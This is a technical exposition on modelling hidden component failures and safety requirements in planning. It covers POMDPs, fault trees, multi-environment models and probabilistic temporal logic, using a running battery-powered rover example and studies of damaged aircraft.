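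A constant failure probability implies that the motor does not age. To model wear, engineers need at least one more condition, such as "worn", in which failure is more likely. The probability can also depend on the action, so that hard driving is riskier than gentle driving.

Each added component multiplies the number of states. If each of n components can be in k conditions, there are kⁿ combinations of conditions, and the model may need a separate copy of every position and charge level for each combination. Twenty components that either work or have failed give about a million combinations. If each can also be degraded, there are about 3.5 billion.

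Engineers can keep a separate belief for each component if the components fail independently and each has a sensor that responds only to that component. A shared sensor makes these beliefs depend on each other. Suppose the rover also has a cooling pump that fails as often as the motor, and the light comes on with probability 0.9 if either or both have failed. After one light, the belief in a failed motor is 0.134. If the rover then finds that the pump has broken, this belief falls back to 0.01, because with a broken pump the light is equally likely whether or not the motor has failed.

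Singh and Willcox, in *Methodology for Path Planning with Dynamic Data-Driven Flight Capability Estimation*, applied a hidden health variable to a simulated unmanned aircraft with a damaged wing. Before the flight, they used physics simulations to build a library of damage states. For each damage state d, the library gives the strain that sensors on the wings would measure and the probability that the aircraft can perform a given manoeuvre without stalling or overloading its structure. In flight, the aircraft updates its belief over the library and averages:

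Pr(manoeuvre is feasible) = Σ_d Pr(manoeuvre is feasible | d) × b(d)

The planner allows only manoeuvres for which this average is above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, the aircraft may still attempt a turn that would certainly break the wing in one damage state, as long as the belief in that state is no more than 10%.

The simulations covered 73 damage states, all on the upper surface of the right wing, with 50 missions for each. The library contained only 10 of these states. Survivability was 15% higher than with a planner that always assumed an intact aircraft, and the strain exceeded its limit in only one of the 3,650 missions. But the damage stayed the same throughout each mission, so the simulations did not test a failure that occurs mid-flight.

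### Deriving the health model from a fault tree

Spacecraft engineers often already have their component failures listed in a fault tree, a diagram that combines basic events, such as the failure of a memory unit, through AND and OR gates into the failure of the whole system. A dynamic fault tree can also express the order of failures and the use of spare parts. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (2020) describes how Storm translates such a tree into a Markov model. Storm merges symmetrical parts of the tree to reduce the number of states. If the model is still too large, Storm can build only some of the states and compute safe lower and upper bounds on measures such as reliability.

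A conventional dynamic fault tree fixes the order in which the system uses its spares. Müller, Noll and Gerndt (2018) leave this order open in *Synthesizing Failure Detection, Isolation, and Recovery Strategies from Nondeterministic Dynamic Fault Trees*. They turn the tree into a Markov automaton, which has choices like an MDP but lets failures happen at random moments in continuous time. The recovery strategy is the best way of making those choices.

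That method assumes that the spacecraft detects every failure immediately. In practice, a watchdog may check a unit only at intervals, a fault may show up only when a larger subsystem stops working, and the monitoring equipment can fail too. Müller's dissertation on fault detection, isolation and recovery (FDIR), *Synthesizing FDIR Recovery Strategies for Space Systems* (2023), adds a MONITOR gate for these cases. The gate specifies which events the spacecraft can observe and after what delay, and it has an input that represents failure of the monitor itself. Müller then groups the states that the spacecraft cannot distinguish and tracks a belief over each group.

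Suppose two units share one spare, either unit's failure stops the system, and the spacecraft can observe only that the system has stopped. If unit A fails three times as often as unit B, the belief is 75% that A has failed, so giving the spare to A restores the system with probability 0.75. A separate monitor on either unit would show which one had failed. However, the MONITOR gate has no false-alarm rate, so the rover's fault light would need further modelling.

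Fault trees save engineers from writing out the states by hand, but the number of states still grows quickly. When every failure was visible, Müller's program solved only 21 of 156 benchmark trees within ten minutes each. It solved 143 when it first split the trees into independent parts, but this number fell to 82 if components could also be repaired. The method also had difficulty with delayed observation.

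### Widening the transition intervals

An interval POMDP can cover damage without a health variable if its transition intervals are wide enough. This adds no states and requires no failure probability. But the model no longer records that a broken part stays broken, which can make the result badly wrong.

Suppose the rover's state records only the moves made and the charge left. Averaged over all trips, the probability that a move uses 2 units of charge rises from 0.01 at the first move to 0.039 at the fourth. An interval from 0.01 to 0.04 contains all of these averages, but with this interval, a move that uses 2 units does not make the next one more likely to do so. The rover is stranded only if at least three of its four moves use 2 units. The highest probability of this that the interval allows is 0.00025, about 80 times lower than the correct 0.0199.

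To be sound, the interval must contain the probability under every possible history. This probability is 0.01 if the motor was healthy before the move and 1 if it had already failed. With an interval from 0.01 to 1, the bound is now correct but useless, because the worst case is a rover that uses twice the energy from the first move and is certain to be stranded.

Some algorithms make the result even more pessimistic. Bovy, Suilen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Environment POMDPs* that methods for uncertain POMDPs usually assume rectangularity, which means that the probabilities in different states can take their worst values independently. Suppose a collision has jammed a rover's steering so that it cannot turn in one direction, but nobody knows whether that is left or right. A rectangular model also includes a rover that cannot turn left at one junction and cannot turn right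 at the next, although neither jam would cause this. A policy that guards against this impossible combination may avoid routes that are safe with either jam.

Intervals are more useful when combined with a health variable. The state then records whether the motor has failed, and the interval represents only uncertainty about the failure rate.

### A list of possible models

A multi-environment POMDP keeps each damage pattern whole. It consists of n POMDPs, called environments, with the same states, actions and observations. Their transition probabilities, observation models and rewards may differ. One environment is the true one, but the agent does not know which, and there is no probability distribution over them. The aim is to find the policy with the best worst case:

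max over policies π of min over environments i of Vᵢ(π)

Here Vᵢ(π) is the expected reward of π in environment i, or its probability of success if success earns 1 and failure 0. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) mentions a robot with several possible actuator models as one use. Brice and colleagues argue that optimising the average under an arbitrary prior can hide poor behaviour in one of the models.

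In an ordinary POMDP, some deterministic policy is always at least as good as any randomised one. Brice and colleagues use a one-step example to show that this is no longer true with several environments. In the first of two environments, action b earns 1 and action a earns nothing, and in the second these rewards are swapped. Either action alone guarantees nothing, but a coin toss between them guarantees an expected reward of 0.5. Two more actions, c and d, are not the best choice in either environment, yet a coin toss between them guarantees an expected reward of 0.75. This would happen if, for example, c earned 0.9 in the first environment and 0.6 in the second, and d earned the reverse. The best robust policy can therefore consist entirely of actions that nobody would choose if they knew the true environment.

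The same thing happens with the rover. Suppose its motor may have broken in storage, with unknown probability. To keep the example small, we assume that a motor that is healthy at the start stays healthy. Success means reaching base if the motor is healthy, or stopping before the rover is stranded if it is broken. A broken motor leaves 2 units of charge after two moves and none after three, so the rover has to decide whether to stop after two readings of the light.

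| Rule | Success with a healthy motor | Success with a broken motor |
|---|---|---|
| Stop if either light is on | 0.9025 | 0.9900 |
| Stop only if both lights are on | 0.9975 | 0.8100 |
| Pick the "either" rule with probability 0.68, otherwise the "both" rule | 0.933 | 0.933 |

The best deterministic rule guarantees 0.9025, while the random mixture guarantees 0.933. The mixture's guarantee is an average over the random draw, and it holds only if the damage is unrelated to the draw. That assumption is reasonable if a motor broke in storage, but not if an attacker can watch the rover choose.

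The robust mixture protects against an unknown prior, but it fails on 6.7% of trips with a healthy motor, compared with 0.25% under the "both" rule. If engineers were willing to assume a 1% chance of a broken motor, they would choose the "both" rule, which almost never stops a healthy rover.

Bovy and colleagues prove that any multi-environment POMDP is equivalent to a single POMDP in which an adversary chooses the initial belief. They add the environment's number to every state. This number never changes and the agent cannot see it, so choosing an environment amounts to choosing where the agent starts.

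In the rover example, let β be the initial belief that the motor is broken. The "either" rule succeeds with probability 0.9025(1 − β) + 0.99β, and the "both" rule with probability 0.9975(1 − β) + 0.81β. Both probabilities are linear in β, and the agent can achieve the higher of the two. The adversary therefore does the most harm where the lines cross, at β = 0.345. At this belief, both rules succeed with probability 0.933 and no other rule does better. The random mixture guarantees this same probability. In larger models, a linear program finds the worst belief, and its dual gives the probabilities with which the agent should mix its policies.

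Brice and colleagues prove that n environments never require a mixture of more than n deterministic policies. They use this to show that for a given number of steps, deciding whether some policy can guarantee a given value is PSPACE-complete, as it is for an ordinary POMDP. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with memory polynomial in the size of the input. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in this class, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any of them.

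In practice, computing time grows with the number of environments. The algorithm by Bovy and colleagues, AB-HSVI, keeps a lower and an upper bound on the best achievable value. It uses the linear program to find the worst initial belief, searches forward from there to tighten the bounds, and repeats until the gap at the worst belief is small. On a small benchmark in which a robot looks for valuable rocks, it took 2.1 times as long as solving each environment separately when there were two environments, 17.7 times as long with three, and 65.1 times as long with four. In a second benchmark, about protecting an endangered bird, problems were usually quicker to solve if the environments differed in their observations rather than in their transitions. If this holds more widely, uncertainty about a sensor is easier to handle than uncertainty about a damaged part.

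The 2026 algorithm is exact and works backwards from the last step. For each policy it computes a list of values, one per environment, and discards the policy if another does at least as well in every environment. It solved a problem with 574 states, 35 environments and 5 steps in 13 minutes, while AB-HSVI had not finished after an hour. But Brice and colleagues solved no problem with more than 7 steps, and found that the number of steps affected computing time most. The algorithm would be able to handle the rover's four moves, but not a drive of several hundred. Policy-gradient methods can handle larger sets of models by searching only among finite-state controllers.

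The true environment is fixed before the first step, so a list containing only "healthy throughout" and "broken from the start" does not cover a motor that fails at move 2. Engineers could add an environment for each possible time of failure, but they would then lose the information that failures are rare. The rover that always drives on would certainly be stranded in the environment where the motor fails at move 2, so its worst-case probability of being stranded would be 1.

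The state should therefore still include whether a component has failed during the mission, and every environment should assign a probability to that failure. The environments can then represent unknown but fixed facts, such as whether a broken motor uses 2 or 3 units per move.

### Exploring what a damaged aircraft can do

Damage to an aircraft's structure can take too many forms to list. Meuleau, Plaunt and colleagues (2010), in *A POMDP for Optimal Motion Planning with Uncertain Dynamics*, a paper from NASA's Ames Research Center, instead treat the damaged aircraft's abilities as an unknown map. The map is a grid of control states. Each control state combines an altitude, airspeed, climb rate and turn rate with the settings of the throttle and control surfaces, and it has one of three values:

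- **Stable:** the aircraft's velocities stay constant as long as the control settings do.
- **Stabilizable:** the aircraft can hold this state only with the help of an adaptive controller, software that compensates for the damage.
- **Unstable:** the aircraft cannot hold this state, and trying to reach it ends in a crash.

The stable and stabilizable states together form the flight envelope. After an accident, the adaptive controller first brings the aircraft to one stable state, and the values of the other states are uncertain. Reaching another control state reveals that state's value without error.

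The belief is a probability distribution over whole maps. In general this would be far too large to store, so the model uses a Markov random field, in which the value of each control state depends directly only on its neighbours in the grid. The probability of a map ω is

Pr(ω) ∝ exp(−Σ Vₓ(ωₓ) − Σ Vₓᵧ(ωₓ, ωᵧ))

The first sum covers all control states x, and the second covers all neighbouring pairs x and y. The functions V are called potentials, and a lower potential makes a value or a pair of values more likely. If the pair potential is lower when neighbours have the same value, a stable state makes its neighbours more likely to be stable. Computing exact probabilities for single states is still intractable, so the planner estimates them by Gibbs sampling, which repeatedly redraws each unknown state's value given its neighbours' values.

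The links between neighbouring states are essential for safety. In an example from Meuleau and colleagues, the planner has calculated that testing right bank angles up to 40 degrees is worthwhile, but it finds an unstable state at 20 degrees. If the model treats neighbouring states as independent, this finding does not raise the estimated risk at steeper angles, so the planner continues towards 40 degrees and crashes the aircraft.

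Reaching an unstable state already means a crash in this model, so the useful warning comes from reaching a stabilizable state. Suppose the next bank angle normally has a 5% chance of being unstable, but a 50% chance if the current one is only stabilizable. If the model treated states as independent, its estimate would stay at 5%. Finding a stable state wouldn't lower the estimate for other states either, so the aircraft would have to test many more of them one by one.

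The planner can choose between two kinds of action. An ordinary action flies towards a landing site using only control states that are almost certainly safe. An exploratory action moves through uncertain control states to a target and then returns. Exploring is worthwhile if it raises the overall probability of landing, despite the risk of a crash:

value of exploring = Σ Pr(o) × V(o), summed over every outcome o except a crash

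Here V(o) is the probability of landing safely after outcome o. Suppose the best known route succeeds with probability 0.80, and a steeper turn would allow a route that succeeds with probability 0.95. If testing the turn succeeds with probability 0.70, ends early but safely with probability 0.26 and causes a crash with probability 0.04, its value is 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.26 × 0.80 = 0.873. This is higher than 0.80, so the aircraft should test the turn. If the crash probability were 0.15 and the probability of success 0.59, the value would be 0.769, and the aircraft should take the known route. The decision also depends on the surroundings, because testing a steeper turn is not worth any risk if a suitable runway lies straight ahead.

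Until the aircraft crashes, each control state is unknown, known to be stable or known to be stabilizable, so a grid of N states has up to 3ᴺ beliefs. To reduce this number, the planner explores along a few fixed paths and turns back at the first stabilizable state. A path of eight steps then has only nine outcomes to plan for, apart from a crash.

Meuleau and colleagues implemented a much simpler version of the full model. Its map had only two dimensions, bank angle and descent rate, and ignored the effects of altitude and speed. It produced conditional plans, such as testing right turns first, then landing by the shortest route if they work or testing left turns if they don't. The most complex plan took about 17 seconds to compute on a laptop, longer than the 10 seconds or so they considered acceptable in an emergency. They reported example plans and computing times, but no crash rates.

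The planner's probability of landing is also not a sound bound, because the planner ignores the risk of instability in any control state where that risk is at most a small number ε. With ε = 0.01, a route through 20 such states could have an additional risk of up to 20%.

### The emergency landing planner in a simulator

The POMDP extended an earlier planner, which Meuleau, Plaunt and colleagues described in *An Emergency Landing Planner for Damaged Aircraft* (2009). The earlier planner assumes that the damaged aircraft's flight envelope is known. It combines the envelope with data on weather, terrain and runways, and gives the pilots a list of landing sites and routes ranked by risk.

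Meuleau, Neukom and colleagues tested this planner in a full-motion airliner simulator in 2010 (*The Emergency Landing Planner Experiment*). Five teams of professional airline pilots each flew 16 scenarios over two days, with damage to the tail or left wing. For comparison, the pilots in some runs received only a list of nearby airports or a ranking of runways without routes.

In poor weather, pilots generally decided faster with the planner. In a few especially difficult cases, they took more than 20 minutes with the simple list and 4 to 5 minutes with the planner. In mild weather the planner brought no measurable improvement, although the pilots still preferred it. How much the planner helped did not depend on the severity of the damage, possibly because the adaptive controller kept the aircraft steady enough for the pilots to study their options.

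Several teams chose a 13,000-foot runway at Colorado Springs despite blowing snow and a strong crosswind, and almost all of them crashed. The planner had ranked that runway low. Its top-ranked runway was 7,000 feet long, with good visibility and a headwind, and the teams that used it generally landed safely. These results support the ranking, but the evidence is limited because only five teams took part, they became familiar with the scenarios, and some were tired by the second afternoon.

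The experiment did not test the POMDP, because the simulator's damage models supplied the flight envelope. Meuleau and colleagues call knowing the envelope the biggest assumption behind their work. Engineers can calculate it in advance for an engine failure, but not for arbitrary damage. The planner also assumes that the envelope stays constant. If fuel leaks from a damaged left wing, for example, the aircraft may tend to roll left at first, then right as that wing gets lighter. The safer crosswind direction then depends on how long the aircraft takes to reach the runway.

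### Failures missing from the model

A belief's probabilities always sum to 1 over the model's states, so it cannot represent the possibility that none of those states is correct. Suppose the rover's motor is healthy but its battery has started to leak, draining an extra unit of charge on every move. The light does not respond to leaks and will probably stay off. After two moves without a light, the rover assigns a probability of 0.0012 to a failed motor. It is almost certain that it has 4 units of charge left, but it has only 2 and the next move will strand it.

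The 63 damage states that Singh and Willcox left out of their library had a similar effect. Most often, the belief settled on the most similar damage in the library. In other cases it spread evenly over the library or kept changing. Singh and Willcox treat an even or unstable belief as a sign of unknown damage, and their planner then assumes the worst case in the library. This check misses unknown damage when the belief settles on a library entry. Such misses did little harm in their tests, where all the damage was in the same part of the wing, but damage elsewhere could produce strain readings similar to those of a library entry and still affect the aircraft differently.

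Engineers can add a general "unknown failure" to the state, with pessimistic dynamics and no warning light. If such a failure has probability 0.001 per move and doubles the rover's consumption, the chance of being stranded rises from 0.0199 to 0.0219. The 0.001 is hard to choose because there are no test data for a failure nobody has thought of. The 2009 landing planner makes a similar allowance for further deterioration by assuming a 0.99 probability of keeping control over each nautical mile. Over 100 miles, this alone would reduce the chance of success to 37%. Meuleau and colleagues use these numbers only to rank landing sites, so that sites with shorter routes rank higher. The pilots in the simulator tended to neglect this risk and flew long distances in badly damaged aircraft.

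A model can also include every component but omit a common cause that makes several fail at once. On 19 July 1989, the rear engine of United Airlines flight 232 broke apart. Debris cut hydraulic lines in the tail, all the hydraulic fluid drained, and the pilots could no longer move any control surface. A flight instructor on board regained some control by varying the thrust of the two remaining engines, and 185 of the 296 people on board survived the crash landing.

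Common causes can account for most of the risk of simultaneous failure even when they produce only a small share of individual failures. Suppose a rover has two motors, either of which can drive it alone, and each fails with probability 0.01 per move. If the failures are independent, both motors fail on the same move with probability 0.0001. If one failure in ten comes from a common cause, such as a voltage surge, that probability rises to about 0.0011. The model then needs a direct transition from "both healthy" to "both failed". In a dynamic fault tree, a functional dependency gate represents this by making several basic events happen together.

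A common cause can also disable the sensor that should report the failure. If one motor failure in five also burns out the rover's light, the detection rate falls from 0.9 to 0.72. A burned-out light never comes on, so a rover that still assumes a detection rate of 0.9 will put the probability of a failed motor at only about 0.0012, however many moves it makes without a warning.

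## Stating the safety requirement: fuel, speed and probability limits

To verify that a rover is safe, we need a more precise requirement than "do not run out of fuel." The requirement must say how small the chance of running out has to be, over what period, and whether that limit applies only at the start of the trip or again after every sensor reading. It must also say which policies and which values of the uncertain probabilities it covers. Without these details, two engineers could disagree about whether the same rover is safe because they checked different requirements.

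### Reachability and temporal logic

The first step is to mark the unsafe states with a label, which is a name attached to a set of states. In the rover model, the unsafe states have the label "stranded". A reachability requirement limits the probability of ever entering such a state:

Pr(the rover ever enters a state labelled "stranded") ≤ λ

A time-bounded requirement counts only the first k steps. The rover that always drives on cannot be stranded within two moves, but it is stranded within three with probability 0.0199. The bound makes little difference on a four-move trip, but it matters more for a machine that keeps working. A rover that drove for years without repairs would certainly have a motor failure eventually, so it could not meet any limit below 1 on the chance of ever failing. It could still meet a limit of 0.1 for each shift of 10 moves, because a motor that is healthy at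 the start of a shift fails during it with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 0.096.

Temporal logic is a formal notation for statements about how a system behaves over time. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) adds probabilities to it. The language of the model checker PRISM, which Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe in their 2022 survey, builds on PCTL and includes these operators:

| Notation | Meaning |
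|---|---|
| F a | The system eventually enters a state labelled a |
| F≤k a | It does so within k steps |
| G a | Every state it passes through has the label a |
| a U b | It eventually enters a state labelled b, and every state before that has the label a |
| P≤λ [ … ] | The probability of the behaviour in brackets is at most λ |
| R≤q [C≤k] | The expected total cost over the first k steps is at most q |

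With a safety threshold of 0.05, the rover's requirement becomes P≤0.05 [F stranded]. The rover that always drives on satisfies this. To require that the rover also gets home, an engineer can write P≥0.95 [¬stranded U base], where ¬ means "not". The same rover gets home with probability 0.9801, so it satisfies this formula too. Replacing the bound with a question mark turns a formula into a query. The query Pmax=? [F stranded] returns the highest probability of stranding under any policy, which is 0.0199. Every policy therefore meets the stranding requirement if the threshold is 0.0199 or higher, and at least one policy violates it if the threshold is lower.

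Many technical standards set safety integrity levels, which are acceptable probabilities or rates of failure. Kwiatkowska and colleagues note in their 2025 survey that the formulas for such requirements are usually simple. Checking them can still take a lot of computation if the probabilities are very low or the system has many components.

### Counting charge

The formula F stranded does not mention charge, so the rover's state has to record the units left. The drawback of this classical method, according to *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm*, is that the model grows with the resource bound. A charge between 0 and 6 units has 7 possible levels if the model counts whole units and 61 if it counts tenths.

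Storm can instead attach the charge to the transitions as a cost and solve a series of problems on the smaller model that remains. The rover shows how this works. Let h(n, c) be the probability that a rover with a healthy motor, n moves from base and with c units left, is stranded if it always drives on. If the motor fails at the next move, all n moves use 2 units each, so the rover is stranded exactly when c is less than 2n. Otherwise it uses 1 unit and has one move fewer to make:

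h(n, c) = 0.01 × [c < 2n] + 0.99 × h(n − 1, c − 1)

The square bracket equals 1 if the condition in it is true and 0 if it is false. With 4 units and two moves left, the rover gets home even with a broken motor, so h(2, 4) = 0. Then h(3, 5) = 0.01 and h(4, 6) = 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0199, as before.

Each value depends only on values for less charge, so a program can work upwards from an empty battery. Hahn and Hartmanns (2016), in *Efficient Algorithms for Time- and Cost-Bounded Probabilistic Model Checking*, present three algorithms that avoid copying the model for every level of a resource. They obtain the results for all smaller budgets at no extra cost. For the rover that always drives on, these results are:

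| Units of charge at the start | Probability of being stranded |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0394 |
| 5 | 0.0297 |
| 6 | 0.0199 |
| 7 | 0.0100 |
| 8 | 0 |

An engineer can also use the table to find the smallest battery that meets a given threshold. A threshold of 0.015, for example, requires 7 units.

These algorithms apply to models whose state is visible, but they also work for a POMDP once a finite-state controller has fixed the actions, because the result is a Markov chain. But to search for a good policy, the planner must include the charge in its belief, since the rover cannot read its gauge.

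### Expected, chance and absolute limits

A limit on charge can apply to the average use, the chance of running out, or the use on every possible trip. The rover that always drives on meets the first two limits below but violates the third.

| Kind of limit | Requirement | Result | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected use | The four moves need at most 6 units on average | 4.10 units | Yes |
| Chance of exhaustion | P≤0.05 [F stranded] | 0.0199 | Yes |
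| Absolute | No possible trip ends in stranding | Two of the five trips do | No |

Four moves need 4 units of charge, plus 1 more for each move made with a failed motor. The probability that the motor has failed is 0.01 at the first move, 0.0199 at the second, 0.0297 at the third and 0.0394 at the fourth. These add up to 0.099, so the four moves need 4.10 units on average. This average includes charge that the moves would need but the battery cannot supply. If it counted only the charge drawn from the battery, it could never exceed 6, and every rover would meet the limit.

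An expected limit is a poor safeguard against running out. A rover that needed 4 units on 60% of trips and 8 on the rest would need 5.6 on average, yet it would be stranded on 40% of its trips. Expected limits are still common in planning research. For example, *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) seeks the policy with the highest expected reward whose expected discounted cost stays below a threshold. Discounting gives later costs less weight, which suits money better than a battery, because each unit used drains the battery equally whether it is used early or late.

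Such a limit usually applies only at the start, so low costs after some observations can make up for high costs after others. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a rover that must choose between two tunnels in a cave. Tunnel A offers more reward but is rocky with probability 0.5, and driving over rocks adds a cost of 10 for wheel damage. Tunnel B has no rocks. The limit on expected cost is 5, and the rover's sensor identifies the terrain correctly 80% of the time.

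The expected cost of tunnel A rises to 8 if the sensor indicates rocks and falls to 2 if it indicates clear ground. The two readings are equally likely, so a rover that takes tunnel A whatever the reading has an expected cost of exactly 5, which meets the limit. In the simplified version that Ho and colleagues work out, this policy is optimal, even though it sends the rover into tunnel A after a reading of rocks when tunnel B is safe. They call this "stochastic self-destruction". A rover that planned again after that reading, with the same limit of 5, would choose tunnel B, contradicting its original plan.

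The rover on its way to base has the same problem. After two lights in a row, the expected charge for the whole trip is 7.1 units if it drives on, which is over the limit of 6. The overall average is still under the limit, at 4.10, because two lights in a row are rare.

Ho and colleagues solve the problem by applying the limit again after every history. The expected cost so far plus the expected cost still to come must never exceed the original limit. Under this rule, the cave rover has to avoid tunnel A after a reading of rocks. The rule still allows some costly outcomes, because the rover may be unlucky even after a reading of clear ground.

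*Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Gan and Mandal, 2026) also imposes a limit after every history, but only on the expected discounted cost from that point on, with a threshold that depends on the current state. Which rule is better depends on what the cost represents. A battery does not refill when the rover reaches a new state, so its limit should include past use. The risk of hitting a pedestrian in the next street does not depend on how safe the last street was, so a limit on future risk alone makes more sense there.

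Under Gan and Mandal's rule, memory can be useful even when the agent sees the full state. In their example, two starting states lead to the same third state, where one action earns a reward but also has a cost. The threshold in one starting state rules out this cost, while the threshold in the other permits it, so the agent must remember where it started to act optimally. Finding even a nearly optimal policy without memory is NP-hard, so a fast general algorithm is unlikely to exist. When memory is allowed, Gan and Mandal can find a nearly optimal policy in polynomial time.

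A chance limit can cover all steps together, as in *Planning on a (Risk) Budget* (2021), which limits the total probability of collision. A planner can then accept more risk at some steps than at others. For the rover, dividing a total limit of 0.05 equally among four moves would allow a risk of 0.0125 per move. All of the rover's risk falls on the third move, after which it is stranded with probability 0.0199, so it meets the total limit but would exceed the per-move limit.

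A consumption MDP models absolute limits on a resource. In the version that *Efficient Strategy Synthesis for MDPs with Resource Constraints* (2021) uses, each action consumes a fixed amount of the resource that depends on the state, certain reload states restore the resource to full capacity, and the resource is depleted if its level falls below 0. *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Multi-Agent Minimal-Capacity Planning* (2021) calls a strategy safe only if no run it can produce, however improbable, depletes the resource. Blahoudek, Brázdil and colleagues show in *Qualitative Controller Synthesis for Consumption Markov Decision Processes* (2020) how to compute such strategies in polynomial time when the agent can see the state.

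The rover cannot get home under an absolute ban on stranding. Its motor may have failed on the first move without turning on the light, so a third move always carries some risk of stranding, whatever the light has shown. The rover can therefore make two moves and must then stop. Only a larger battery would help, and the table of capacities shows that 8 units are enough.

### A speed limit that depends on the brakes

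Unlike charge, speed does not accumulate, so a model only needs to record the current speed and label the states in which it is too high. Deciding which speeds are too high is harder.

Suppose a vehicle has a clear view of 20 m and must be able to stop within that distance. At speed v and constant deceleration a, the braking distance is v²/(2a). The highest safe speed over a distance d is therefore

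v = √(2ad)

To be able to stop within 20 m, a vehicle with healthy brakes that slow it by 4 m/s² can travel at up to √160 = 12.6 m/s, or about 46 km/h. With worn brakes that slow it by only 2 m/s², the limit is √80 = 8.9 m/s, or 32 km/h. At 12.6 m/s with worn brakes, the vehicle would need 40 m to stop and would hit an obstacle 20 m away at 8.9 m/s. These limits assume that it brakes at once. A reaction time of half a second lowers them to 10.8 and 8.0 m/s.

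The label "too fast" therefore depends on a hidden variable. If reaction time is ignored, it applies to states with healthy brakes and a speed above 12.6 m/s, and to states with worn brakes and a speed above 8.9 m/s. The requirement is P≤λ [F too fast]. A vehicle with a known speed of 11 m/s is too fast only if its brakes are worn, so if its belief state gives worn brakes a probability of 0.03, the probability that it is currently too fast is also 0.03. Never exceeding 8.9 m/s would avoid this risk, but each kilometre would then take 112 seconds instead of 91. If the model groups speeds into bands, the label must cover any band that contains an unsafe speed.

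Regulators usually write speed limits as fixed numbers. According to RDW's *ALKS*, a summary from the Dutch vehicle authority, the UN regulation on automated lane keeping systems first allowed automated driving at up to 60 km/h, and a later version allows 130 km/h. A vehicle travelling at 60 km/h needs 35 m to stop with the example's healthy brakes and 69 m with the worn ones. At 130 km/h, the distances are 163 m and 326 m. GlobalAutoRegs, a website on vehicle regulation, records that proposals from the experts who worked on the higher limit in 2021 included strategies to adapt speed when braking performance or detection range is impaired.

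### Limits on the belief and limits on the probability

In *Control Theory Meets POMDPs*, Ahmadi, Jansen and colleagues (2020) require the total belief in the unsafe states to be at most λ, either at one chosen time or at all times. This is stronger than a limit on the probability of an unsafe outcome, because it has to hold after every history that can occur.

Consider the requirement that the rover's belief in a failed motor never exceeds 0.1. After two moves, the light can have produced four histories:

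| First light | Second light | Probability of this history | Belief in a failed motor |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | 0.0110 | 0.777 |
| On | Off | 0.0475 | 0.020 |
| Off | On | 0.0559 | 0.167 |
| Off | Off | 0.8856 | 0.001 |

The rover violates the belief limit in two of these histories. A light after the first move already raises the belief to 0.154, so the rover is certain to satisfy the limit only if it never moves. However, the probability that the motor fails within two moves is 0.0199, so the rover satisfies the requirement that this probability be at most 0.1.

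A belief limit always implies the corresponding probability limit if the unsafe condition is permanent. To prove this, let U be the set of states with a failed motor, and let b_h(U) be the belief in U after a history h of k moves. Suppose b_h(U) ≤ λ for every possible history. A failed motor stays failed, so the motor has failed within k moves exactly when the state after move k is in U. By the law of total probability,

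Pr(failure within k moves) = Σₕ Pr(h) × b_h(U) ≤ Σₕ Pr(h) × λ = λ

The last step holds because the probabilities of all histories add up to 1. The table shows that the converse is false. Its four beliefs average 0.0199 when weighted by the probabilities of their histories, yet one of them is 0.777.

The proof fails if the system can leave the unsafe states. Suppose a robot has an independent 5% chance of being in a hazard at each step, and its sensors reveal nothing. Its belief that it is in the hazard stays at 0.05, but the probability that it is in the hazard at least once in 20 steps is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64. Engineers can fix this by adding a flag to the state that records whether the robot has ever been in the hazard. The belief must also come from the correct model. If a rover's light has burned out but its model assumes the light works, the calculated belief can stay very low while the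 real risk rises.

A probability limit does give some control over beliefs. By Markov's inequality, if the motor has failed with probability p, the chance that the belief in failure is x or more is at most p/x. For the rover after two moves, this means the belief is at least 0.5 on at most 4% of trips, and the actual figure is 1.1%.

Limiting the future risk from each belief is often more useful. *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning* (2022) requires the probability of staying safe for the rest of the planning period to be high enough from every belief along the way. The rover can meet such a limit because it can stop. With a limit of 0.1 on the future risk of being stranded, it must stop after two moves if the second light is on, whatever the first one showed. If the second light is off, it may drive on. This policy stops on 6.7% of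 trips and reduces the overall probability of being stranded from 0.0199 to 0.0020. The paper uses the same limit throughout and leaves open how it should vary during a trip.

PCTL cannot directly express a limit of this kind. It allows one P operator inside another, but the inner probability is then calculated from the true state rather than the belief. If the rover always drives on and its motor fails at the first move, the chance of being stranded is 1 from then on, even while the light stays off and the rover has no reason to stop.

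### Fixed and changing probabilities

In an interval POMDP, a requirement must also hold for every allowed value of the uncertain probabilities. These values may stay fixed for the whole trip or change at each step. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the choice with a delivery drone. A dented blade makes the drone drift with an unknown probability that stays the same throughout the flight. Wind also makes it drift, but with a probability that changes.

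Their paper describes the problem as a game between the agent and "nature", an imaginary opponent that picks the worst values. Each round has four steps:

1. Both players receive their observations of the current state.
2. The agent picks an action.
3. Nature picks values for the uncertain probabilities from the allowed set.
4. The next state is drawn at random with these probabilities.

Under full stickiness, nature's first choice for each probability holds for the rest of the game, while under zero stickiness nature can choose again in every round. Partial stickiness covers cases in between. For example, a city may try out different positions for the monitors in its no-fly zones before settling on one. The value of the game is the highest expected reward the agent can guarantee whatever nature chooses. Bovy and colleagues prove that some agent policy achieves this value in games with a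 fixed number of steps. It remains an open question whether this also holds for games of unlimited length with discounted rewards.

When the agent sees the full state and the uncertain probabilities in different states are independent, the result is the same whether the probabilities are fixed or can change. The agent then needs no memory, so it does the same thing each time it returns to a state, and nature gains nothing by varying the probabilities. In a POMDP the agent usually needs memory, and nature can exploit this by choosing different probabilities for different histories. In a small example from Bovy and colleagues, the value is 66⅔ if the probabilities are fixed and 65½ if they can change.

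The order in which the agent and nature choose can matter far more. In their second example, nature picks a probability between 0.1 and 0.9. If nature sees the agent's action first, it picks 0.1 against one action and 0.9 against the other, and the agent earns at most 30. If nature must choose first, its best choice is 0.5, and the agent earns 150. Engineers should therefore ask whether the cause of the uncertainty could respond to the agent's latest action.

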